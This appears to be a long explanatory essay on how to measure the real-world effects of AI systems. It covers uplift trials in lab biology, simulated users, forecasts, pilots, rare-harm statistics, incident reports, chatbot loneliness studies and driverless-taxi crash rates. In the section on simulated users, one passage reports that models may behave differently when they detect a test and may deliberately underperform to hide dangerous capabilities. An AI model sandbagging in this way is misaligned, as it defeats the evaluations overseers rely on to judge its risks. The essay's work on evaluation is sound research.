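Measuring later can also reverse a result, in either direction. A programmer may be slower in the first month with a new tool but faster by the sixth. An analyst may save an hour a day at first but, after two years, miss mistakes they once would have caught. The undergraduates who wrote essays with AI lost almost half of their advantage on unaided tests within a week, so one early test is not enough. Evaluators can choose an early and a late test date in advance, though developers may have replaced the model by the later date.

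### Who gains and who loses

The average in the school example also hides a harm. The 80 confident pupils each score six marks more than they would with no tutor, and the 20 struggling pupils each score six fewer. The tutor has therefore failed if the head teacher's aim is to help pupils who are behind.

Studies differ on who benefits from AI. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an AI assistant helped everyone, but less educated participants gained 0.41 standard deviations more. With AI, they outperformed more educated people working without it. But *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) cites an experiment in Kenya in which entrepreneurs who had been doing well did better with AI and those who had been doing badly did worse.

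How people use a system may explain part of the difference. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 318 university students. Those who engaged little with the AI did not improve significantly, and in some cases did worse than the control group. This finding is weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because the researchers randomised access to AI but students decided how to use it.

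An evaluation should report each group's change against its own baseline, as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can narrow when one group is harmed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on an AI assistant for customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba. The gap in service quality between the weakest and best performers narrowed, partly because the weakest improved and partly because the quality of the best performers' service fell significantly.

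Evaluators also have to choose the groups before they see the results. If a system has no effect on any of 20 groups, a conventional significance test will still flag about one of them by chance. In small groups, as in Austin, the estimate of a real harm may be too uncertain to distinguish it from noise. Requiring proof of harm would leave some small groups unprotected, so a large apparent harm is a good reason to collect more data even when it isn't statistically significant.

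### Effects beyond the user

An AI system can help each user without helping society. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs at firms that will interview 20 of them. Researchers give half the applicants an AI writing assistant, and that half gets 12 interviews while the others get eight. The assistant appears to raise an applicant's chances by 50%. But the assisted applicants gained at the expense of the comparison group, and if all 100 had the assistant, the firms would still interview only 20.

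Total use matters as well as the effect of each use. If a developer halves the electricity needed for an answer and people ask three times as many questions, total consumption rises by half. Total crashes could also rise if cheap driverless taxis led people to travel more. But with 68% fewer crashes per mile, the taxis would have to drive more than three times the miles they replaced for that to happen. That seems unlikely in the near term, so the taxis probably reduce total crashes as well as crashes per mile.

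Even a thorough evaluation of one product will miss some effects. Suppose five employers screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in five. Each employer would measure a 20% error rate in either case. Somebody would have to track applicants across employers to detect the difference.

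Harms can also build up as information passes from one system to another. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this a cascade and give the example of a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply based on that classification. The process ends with a formal report to the employer, although the employee was only momentarily stressed.

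Each component may have done roughly what its maker intended. The firm that supplied the classifier may never learn about the report, and the employer may not know how the classifier works. Evaluating the finished chatbot would reveal the unnecessary reports if someone checked them, but it might not show which firm should fix the problem. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to examine how components interact, as well as test the model and the finished product. This would be difficult because usually no single organisation sees the whole chain, and AI agents that choose their own tools can assemble a different chain for each task.

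### Who decides which outcomes count?

Developers know best how their systems work, and often have the best data on how people use them. They can also add an outcome to their tests without waiting for legislation. But they have reasons to prefer measuring outcomes that improve with the next model. Schwartz and Waters argue that evaluations reflect the audiences they serve, and that these are mostly model developers and product teams.

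One alternative is to let the organisation that deploys the system choose. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released for comment in August, has organisations build assessments around their own objectives, because AI has too many uses for one test to suit them all. This flexibility is useful, but a deployer's objectives may differ from those of the people its system affects.

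*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) expands on the first stage of CIRCLE and proposes involving people who "stand to be empowered or disadvantaged" by the choice of criteria. Its example is a rail operator that uses AI to rank job applicants. Staff want to know whether the tool saves time, whether they will lose skills and whether they will be blamed for its mistakes. A fourth question is who benefits and who takes on new risks. However, the interviews to clarify the evaluation's purpose are with human resources staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. A rejected applicant would probably first ask whether the tool ignored a relevant qualification.

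Holmes and colleagues also suggest that a language model could help gather priorities when engaging people directly is difficult. This may be a good way to prepare questions, but it is a poor substitute for asking the applicants, especially when the evaluation is supposed to reveal what people building and buying AI have overlooked.

Affected people can identify harms that others miss, but they don't all want the same thing. Parents of confident pupils might vote differently on the new tutor than parents of struggling pupils. Affected people who never use a system are harder to find than its customers.

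A regulator can settle such disagreements and require every company to report the same outcomes, so that products can be compared. But it may choose outcomes because they are easy to count, and companies will then concentrate on those. It might work for regulators to require a short list of serious outcomes, such as injuries and wrongful refusals, and for affected people to help add outcomes specific to each use. Developers would advise on what is feasible but would have no veto.

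### Can harms and benefits share one scale?

A regulator deciding whether to allow a system has to weigh its benefits against its harms. Supporters of a single scale argue that converting every effect into money or years of healthy life at least makes the weighing explicit. Without a common scale, an official may give enormous weight to a vivid harm and almost none to a benefit spread over a million people.

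Critics answer that the conversion hides the most important judgements inside a number. Waymo estimates that over 270 million miles its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. If driverless taxis also put drivers out of work, someone has to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one injury. The people who avoid injury are mostly not the people who lose their jobs, so a favourable total doesn't compensate the drivers. Some critics would add that no amount of convenience for other customers can justify racial discrimination.

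Even combining several measures of one risk requires a judgement. In its pilot, NIST scored applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. One meal planner scored 6.3 with scripted prompts, 3.4 when testers tried to break its rules and 2.8 in ordinary use. Its overall score was the highest of the three, 6.3, rather than the average, 4.2. Taking the worst result is cautious, but here it means the overall score reflects only the scripted test, which involved no human testers.

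A common scale works best when the effects are of the same kind. If a medical tool prevents 50 strokes and causes five, subtracting the five from the 50 is reasonable, though patients should also know who had the five. When the effects are of different kinds, evaluators can report each separately and then show how the verdict depends on the weight given to each. In the school example, the confident pupils gain 480 marks in total and the struggling pupils lose 120, so the new tutor is worse than no tutor if a mark matters more than four times as much for a struggling pupil as for a confident one. A school that did not want to choose a weight could instead reject any tutor that lowers the struggling pupils' average by more than two marks, and compare averages only among the tutors that pass.

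## What can be learned before release?

Before release, evaluators can learn a fair amount about a system's common effects but very little about its rare ones. The six main methods, ordered roughly from least to most realistic, are written impact assessments, expert forecasts, tests with simulated users, human uplift studies, field tests and limited pilots. The more realistic methods tend to be slower and more expensive, and the last two expose people to a system that may harm them. It therefore makes sense to start with the cheaper methods and use the results to decide what to look for with the more expensive ones.

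### Impact assessments

An impact assessment describes who will use a system, what could go wrong and what should prevent it. Some laws require one. The contents vary, but *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists six things that an evaluation of a dangerous capability should state, and the list also works as a template for an impact assessment.

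Suppose an assessor is examining whether a chatbot will help with scam emails. The assessor first defines the harmful outcome, such as a victim losing money. They then describe the scammer and what the scammer already has, perhaps a list of addresses and a bank account but poor English. Next, they identify the barrier the chatbot removes, in this case language, and what that lets the scammer do, which is send more convincing emails. They also identify what still stands in the scammer's way, such as a bank that delays suspicious payments. Finally, they consider whether the same capability helps defenders, since the bank could use the chatbot to spot scams.

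This takes days rather than months and can expose a missing step in an argument. But it produces no new observations, and assessors can only list the harms they think of. An assessor who knew only how well the chatbots diagnosed illnesses on their own would have had little reason to predict the result of the Oxford trial.

### Expert forecasts

A forecast puts numbers on such expectations so that people can check them later. In August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site was running a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate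 predictions) to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but they still expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small and there was only one trial, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology.

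Forecasters can also estimate things that no trial could measure. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their original estimate of the danger outside it. Such estimates can help a regulator interpret a trial, but they are very hard to check, because a year without an outbreak is likely whether the true probability is 0.2% or 2%.

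### Simulated users

Developers increasingly use chatbots to test other chatbots. A language model plays the customer, with instructions such as "you want to return a pair of shoes but have lost the receipt", and evaluators check whether the system being tested handles the request. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that screens its customer-service agent this way. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening caught several faults before customers encountered them. The tests used fake tools that returned plausible replies in place of any that would have changed something real, such as a customer's account, so they could not reveal delays or unwanted side effects in the company's own systems.

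The bigger problem is that simulated people are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with the real people, and the simulators also rated the agents more favourably.

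The error can go in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An evaluator who relied on them could miss a failure that mainly affects those groups, and subtracting a fixed amount from the score would not correct for this.

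Simulated users may still be good enough for choosing between versions of a product. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. A developer could use simulated pupils to discard the worst of five AI tutors, but should not use them to predict how many real pupils the best one will help.

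*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes using real conversations with an earlier model instead of inventing users. After identifying details are removed, the new model writes the next reply, and evaluators count how often it is unacceptable. The developer can publish the expected rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. This method covers ordinary requests that nobody would think to put in a test. However, the conversation stops at the new reply, so evaluators don't learn how the user would have responded. The old conversations also can't include uses that only become possible with the new model.

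A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that models can deliberately underperform to hide dangerous capabilities.

### How a human uplift study works

In a human uplift study, researchers recruit participants who resemble the users they care about and randomly assign them to groups, so that the groups differ only by chance. One group gets the AI system, and the control group gets whatever people would otherwise use. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare the groups on an outcome they chose in advance.

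The effect size can be a difference or a ratio. If 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it, the difference is ten percentage points and the ratio is two. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it can be compared across different kinds of task. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that AI has given people a new ability. In a small trial, though, a single lucky success with AI could also make the ratio infinite.

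They also recommend a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. This shows whether people improve the model's work, pass it on unchanged, or make it worse, as happened with medical advice in the Oxford trial.

### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site ran the largest public trial on AI and laboratory skills that could be misused. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group.

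Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction apart from safety training. Both groups could search the web and watch videos. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

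Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison, because people who give up with AI may differ from people who give up without it.

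Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

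Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to use an equivalence test when a result isn't significant. The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then test whether they can rule out an effect of that size. The confidence interval here ends at 2.62, so the result would reassure a regulator who worried only about a fivefold increase, but not one who worried about a doubling. Researchers have to choose the size in advance because anyone who has seen the interval can choose one just above its upper end.

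Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

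The trial may also understate what a determined person could do. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, all of which a real attacker would have to manage alone.

The measured benefit of AI depends heavily on what participants have to produce. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on paper or on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores were available. The study was small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 doing longer ones that involved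 programming. Still, CSIS cites a similar finding, that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory plan by 4.7. An evaluator would have concluded from written plans alone that AI helped novices enormously, but could not have detected any help by looking only at completed laboratory work.

The models have also improved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly worded questions much worse. Some of these mistakes were in work that can be done entirely on a computer, so poor lab technique doesn't explain all the failures. Repeating the study with current models could show a larger effect. The forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026,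 but they made that forecast before this analysis was published.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

The trial's problems are common. In a project led by the research organisation RAND, Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people and interviewed 16 who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Two researchers independently labelled the themes in each transcript, and the team grouped these themes into nine challenges and nine remedies. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may not represent the trials that such companies run internally.

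The model can change during the study. An interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests under the same name, and the older version was no longer available. In Active Site's trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. If everyone in the AI group gets an update at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. If some people get it earlier than others, it becomes unclear what the researchers are comparing. The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed version until the study ends.

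Another problem is that members of the control group may use AI anyway. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, but four of the 76 people in its control group still admitted to occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to using AI.

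None of this solves the problem that a control group without AI may no longer represent normal life. METR ran into this when programmers refused to work without their AI tools. Interviewees wanted researchers to agree on standard comparisons for common settings and to state clearly which tool or way of working the AI system replaces.

Users' skill also improves with practice. A person who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one at first and a lot six months later. A trial measures how well people use a model now, but a regulator may need to know how well they will use it after two years of practice. Researchers can record participants' experience, balance it between the groups, and offer training. But a few hours of training can't reproduce two years of practice, so the trial may still underestimate the model's effect.

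Trials are also slow compared with the pace of releases. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since one leading biology benchmark cost more, an estimated $2.9 million. They propose running large trials about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each model in between. This works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

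Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a statistical model, and running a new trial when the prediction is worrying. This seems sensible in principle, but fitting such a model would require many comparable trials, and few exist.

### Field tests

In a field test, people use the system where they normally would and for their own purposes. For example, a pupil has homework due and friends to talk to, and can ignore the tutor. The Tennessee school trial was both a field test and a randomised experiment. Researchers can learn from field tests whether people use the system at all, how it fits into their day, and what happens over months. But they lose some control, because pupils in the two groups may share answers or teachers may change their lessons.

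Field tests also show that results from one setting can transfer poorly to another. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors. One suggested that a little practice with AI might help struggling middle-school pupils with mathematics. In the other, an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades. Both the students' ages and the tutors differed, so the two studies cannot show which difference mattered. A developer that had run only the first study might have felt fairly confident releasing its tutor to colleges.

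More field evidence is arriving, at least for education. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to October 2025, found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence. None measured effects on pupils in US schools, and much of the research took place in artificial conditions, such as a single 20-minute session. By November 2026, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 such papers, including five new studies of pupils in US schools, but warned against generalising from those five to US schools as a whole. Most field tests use products that are already on sale. A school district can use the results to judge what to expect from a tutor before adopting it, but they come too late to inform the decision to put the tutor on the market.

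### Limited pilots

In a pilot, the operator runs the real service for a small number of real users, while staff watch for problems and can switch it off. Unlike a simulation, this tests the whole system, including the parts that send refunds or book appointments. The company in *Screen Before You Serve* first uses simulated customers to screen out faulty versions, then runs an evaluation with live customers to help decide on wider release.

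A pilot is much more informative with a comparison group. Companies often release products in phases anyway because they can't serve everyone at once. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this an underused opportunity. If server capacity determines which cities get a system first, researchers can compare people in those cities with people still waiting. If the first users are volunteers, the comparison is much weaker, since enthusiasts may differ from everyone else. A company can avoid this problem with little extra effort by choosing the first users at random from its waiting list.

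Pilots miss effects that depend on scale, such as job applicants losing their advantage once everyone has the writing assistant. Attackers may not bother to study a system with few users, and the operator may give a pilot more attention than it could give the full service. Regulators can make wider release depend on a pilot's results, but they effectively lose that option once anyone can download the model.

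### How many people would it take?

All of these methods struggle with rare harms, partly because a small sample can miss them by chance. Suppose a system harms each user independently with probability *p*. The chance that none of *n* users is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if evaluators observe *n* people and see no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*.

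To rule out a harm that affects more than one person in 100,000, evaluators would therefore need to study about 300,000 people and find no cases. The table applies the rule to some real studies, as if each had looked for a harm and found none. The last column shows how many people the harm could still affect in a user base of 900 million, roughly the number who use ChatGPT each week.

| Study | People | Highest rate of harm not ruled out | People affected among 900 million |
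|---|---|---|---|
| AI group in the trial by Hong and colleagues | 77 | 1 in 26 | 35 million |
| Median study discussed by Paskov and colleagues | 110 | 1 in 37 | 25 million |
| Largest study discussed by Paskov and colleagues | About 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 540,000 |
| Google's study of a symptom chatbot | 13,917 | 1 in 4,600 | 190,000 |
| Hypothetical study | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic. The rows for the two studies in the RAND interviews count all participants, including any in control groups. The rule also assumes that participants resemble users, that the harm appears before the study ends, and that someone notices it. A study of a thousand healthy adults who use a chatbot for a week provides little evidence about its effect on a teenager with depression over a year.

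Many harms also happen without AI, so even one case per 100,000 people can be hard to interpret. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be admitted to hospital in a given month anyway, and a chatbot doubles that rate. Researchers comparing people with and without the chatbot would need about 235,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Evaluators can estimate a rare harm by measuring separately how often a system makes a mistake and how often people act on it. For a medical chatbot, they could replay old conversations to find how often it wrongly reassures someone with urgent symptoms, since a computer can check hundreds of thousands of replies. A much smaller trial could measure how many people stay at home after such a reply. If the chatbot makes the mistake in one conversation in 50,000 and half of those people stay at home, the estimate is one dangerous delay per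 100,000 conversations. This depends on trial participants acting as real patients would, but it is far better than having no estimate.

Three hundred thousand people is about 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI could include that many in the first phase of a release, though it would also need to find out what happened to them. But a tutoring company with 50,000 pupils could not rule out a harm that affects one in 17,000, even if every pupil took part.

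## What can be learned after release?

A popular product has far more users than any trial has participants, so researchers can find harms after release that were too rare to detect before. It is harder to tell how much of what happens to users is caused by the system, because people choose how much to use a chatbot, and those who use it most may already differ from everyone else.

The evidence comes mainly from incident reports, usage records, comparisons of outcome rates, and experiments on live products. Experiments provide the best evidence of cause, but they are rare. Incident reports are poor evidence of how common a harm is, but they are often the first sign of a failure that nobody thought to test for.

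### Incident reports

An incident report exists only if somebody notices a harm, connects it with an AI system and tells whoever keeps the records. Suppose a medical chatbot causes 1,000 dangerous delays in treatment a year. Patients and doctors might notice 200, suspect the chatbot in 100 of those cases and report ten. If a newspaper story then persuades twice as many people to report, the number of reports doubles even though the chatbot is no more dangerous.

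Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments track concrete cases of harm nationally, as part of a permanent system for measuring AI's effects. They thought convening experts whenever a question came up was too slow. Legal duties to report harms would also help, though a company can't report a harm it never hears about.

Under-reporting is especially misleading when it differs between the things people want to compare. In the United States, companies that run driverless cars must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. But according to federal estimates that Waymo cites, police never hear about 60% of human drivers' crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone. Researchers at the IIHS examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars on public roads and estimated that people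 would typically have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would make the self-driving cars look much worse than they are.

Reports also need an exposure denominator, the amount of use (in people, conversations or miles, for example) that researchers divide harms by to get a rate. If a taxi fleet drives three times as far as last year and has twice as many crashes, its crash rate has fallen by a third.

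Even a detailed report may not establish the cause. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* mentions a lawsuit by the family of an American high school student, who allege that ChatGPT guided the teenager to take his own life. A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote, and some replies are unacceptable whatever happens next. But a transcript alone can rarely show whether someone would have lived without the chatbot.

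Even good statistics could not fully settle whether a chatbot caused a particular person's harm. If a chatbot doubled the rate of some harm among its users, it would be responsible for about half of their cases, but researchers could not tell which half. If it raised the rate by 20%, it would be responsible for about one case in six. A regulator can act on such figures because it needs to know how much harm changing the product would prevent, but a court usually has to decide whether the product harmed one person.

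Reports that look like noise individually can reveal a problem when combined. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each kind of document, but too rarely to see a pattern. By combining the reports, the hospital finds that the errors happen when the input is too long.

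A hypothetical example shows why combining them helps. Suppose each of the three tools normally attracts two such reports a month and now attracts four. Chance alone would produce four or more reports for a single tool about 14% of the time, but 12 or more across all three only about 2% of the time.

### Usage records

A developer's logs include conversations that nobody would report. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of a mental-health crisis or unusual attachment to the chatbot in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

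| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them twice.

Whatever the cause of their distress, a company with this many users at risk needs to know how its product responds to them. If ChatGPT replied badly to 1% of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week.

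But the figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any given week even if chatbots did not exist, and some presumably turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell. OpenAI could have recorded the same 0.15% whether the chatbot pushed some users towards suicide, talked some out of it, or made no difference. A rise in the figure would also be ambiguous, since a chatbot that became better at helping people in distress might attract more of them.

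The figures may also be inaccurate counts. Suppose that 700 of every million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that an automated detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the measured rate would be 0.16% instead of 0.07%, and most of those flagged would not be in crisis. A company can correct for this if it knows the detector's error rates, but those are hard to measure for something so rare. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. The detector will also miss people who never mention how they feel.

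Usage records are better evidence of how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians advised on those guidelines, and they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Better replies probably help people, but OpenAI did not measure whether users were better off.

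Privacy makes it hard to go further. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than three million conversations. Nobody read the conversations, and only the labels were kept. This protects users, but it also means nobody can go back to a conversation to understand a surprising result. The researchers analysed only conversations in English. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users, but only those who chose to answer a pop-up.

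The logs end when the user closes the app. To find out whether someone later went to hospital, a company would have to link their conversations to their medical records, which most people would reasonably expect it not to do without permission. People who give permission may differ from those who refuse, so a careful study that respects privacy can still have an unrepresentative sample. Outside researchers also have trouble getting access to the data.

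### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial alongside that analysis. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the person liked). All nine resulting groups used a chatbot.

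Participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, and they socialised slightly less. Because no group went without a chatbot, the researchers caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial compared only different ways of using ChatGPT, so it could not show ChatGPT's overall effect on people.

In a randomised trial of a chatbot, people who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they had been at the start. This doesn't establish that heavy use made them lonelier, because the researchers randomised only the type of conversation and let participants choose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and then talked to the chatbot more.

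The comparisons between voice and text are stronger evidence. People in the voice groups were a little less lonely than people in the text groups after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting. But voice led people to chat for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias the result of a randomised trial.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effects of AI assistants by randomly assigning 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants to help them comply. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. This group also met more people in person. Their mood and broader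 well-being did not change significantly.

Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. The researchers suggest that it had been replacing brief interactions with other people, such as asking a colleague a question. About 8% of the 14-day group wrote at the end that they had gone to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI.

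Participants who had used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from giving it up. If heavy use had made people lonely in the 2025 trial, heavy users should have gained the most from stopping, so this result counts somewhat against that explanation. It is not decisive, because participants estimated their own daily use.

Zhao and colleagues relied on people's own reports of loneliness, and participants knew how long they had to go without AI, so some may have felt less lonely because they expected to. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that the most dependent users might refuse.

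The effect of stopping may also differ from the effect of starting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. Together, these trials suggest that regular use of a general assistant makes people slightly lonelier, though most of the evidence comes from one experiment.

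None of them can explain OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning, because at a rate of 0.15%, a study of 625 people would include about one such person in a given week.

### Comparing crash rates

Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the best example of an AI product with a measured outcome rate. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

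| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Miles are a good denominator for crash rates because every mile carries some risk of a crash. Chatbots have no equivalent, because one conversation may be about a recipe and the next about suicide. Dividing harms by all conversations could make a dangerous product look safe if many of those conversations carry little risk.

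The human rate takes more work to build, and Waymo describes four main steps:

1. Analysts take police crash records and estimates of total mileage for the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers if analysts counted crashes.
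3. They give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city.
4. They raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about.

The fourth step favours Waymo, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the taxis would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, instead of 82%. The other two rows of the table include no such correction.

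Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Its taxis are also newer than most cars, though this seems to explain very little of the difference in injury claims. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than recent models.

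Journeys were not randomly assigned to taxis and human drivers, so an unmeasured difference could explain part of the gap. It seems very unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it would have to make human driving more than five times as dangerous for some reason other than the driver. The separate IIHS analysis found a similar reduction.

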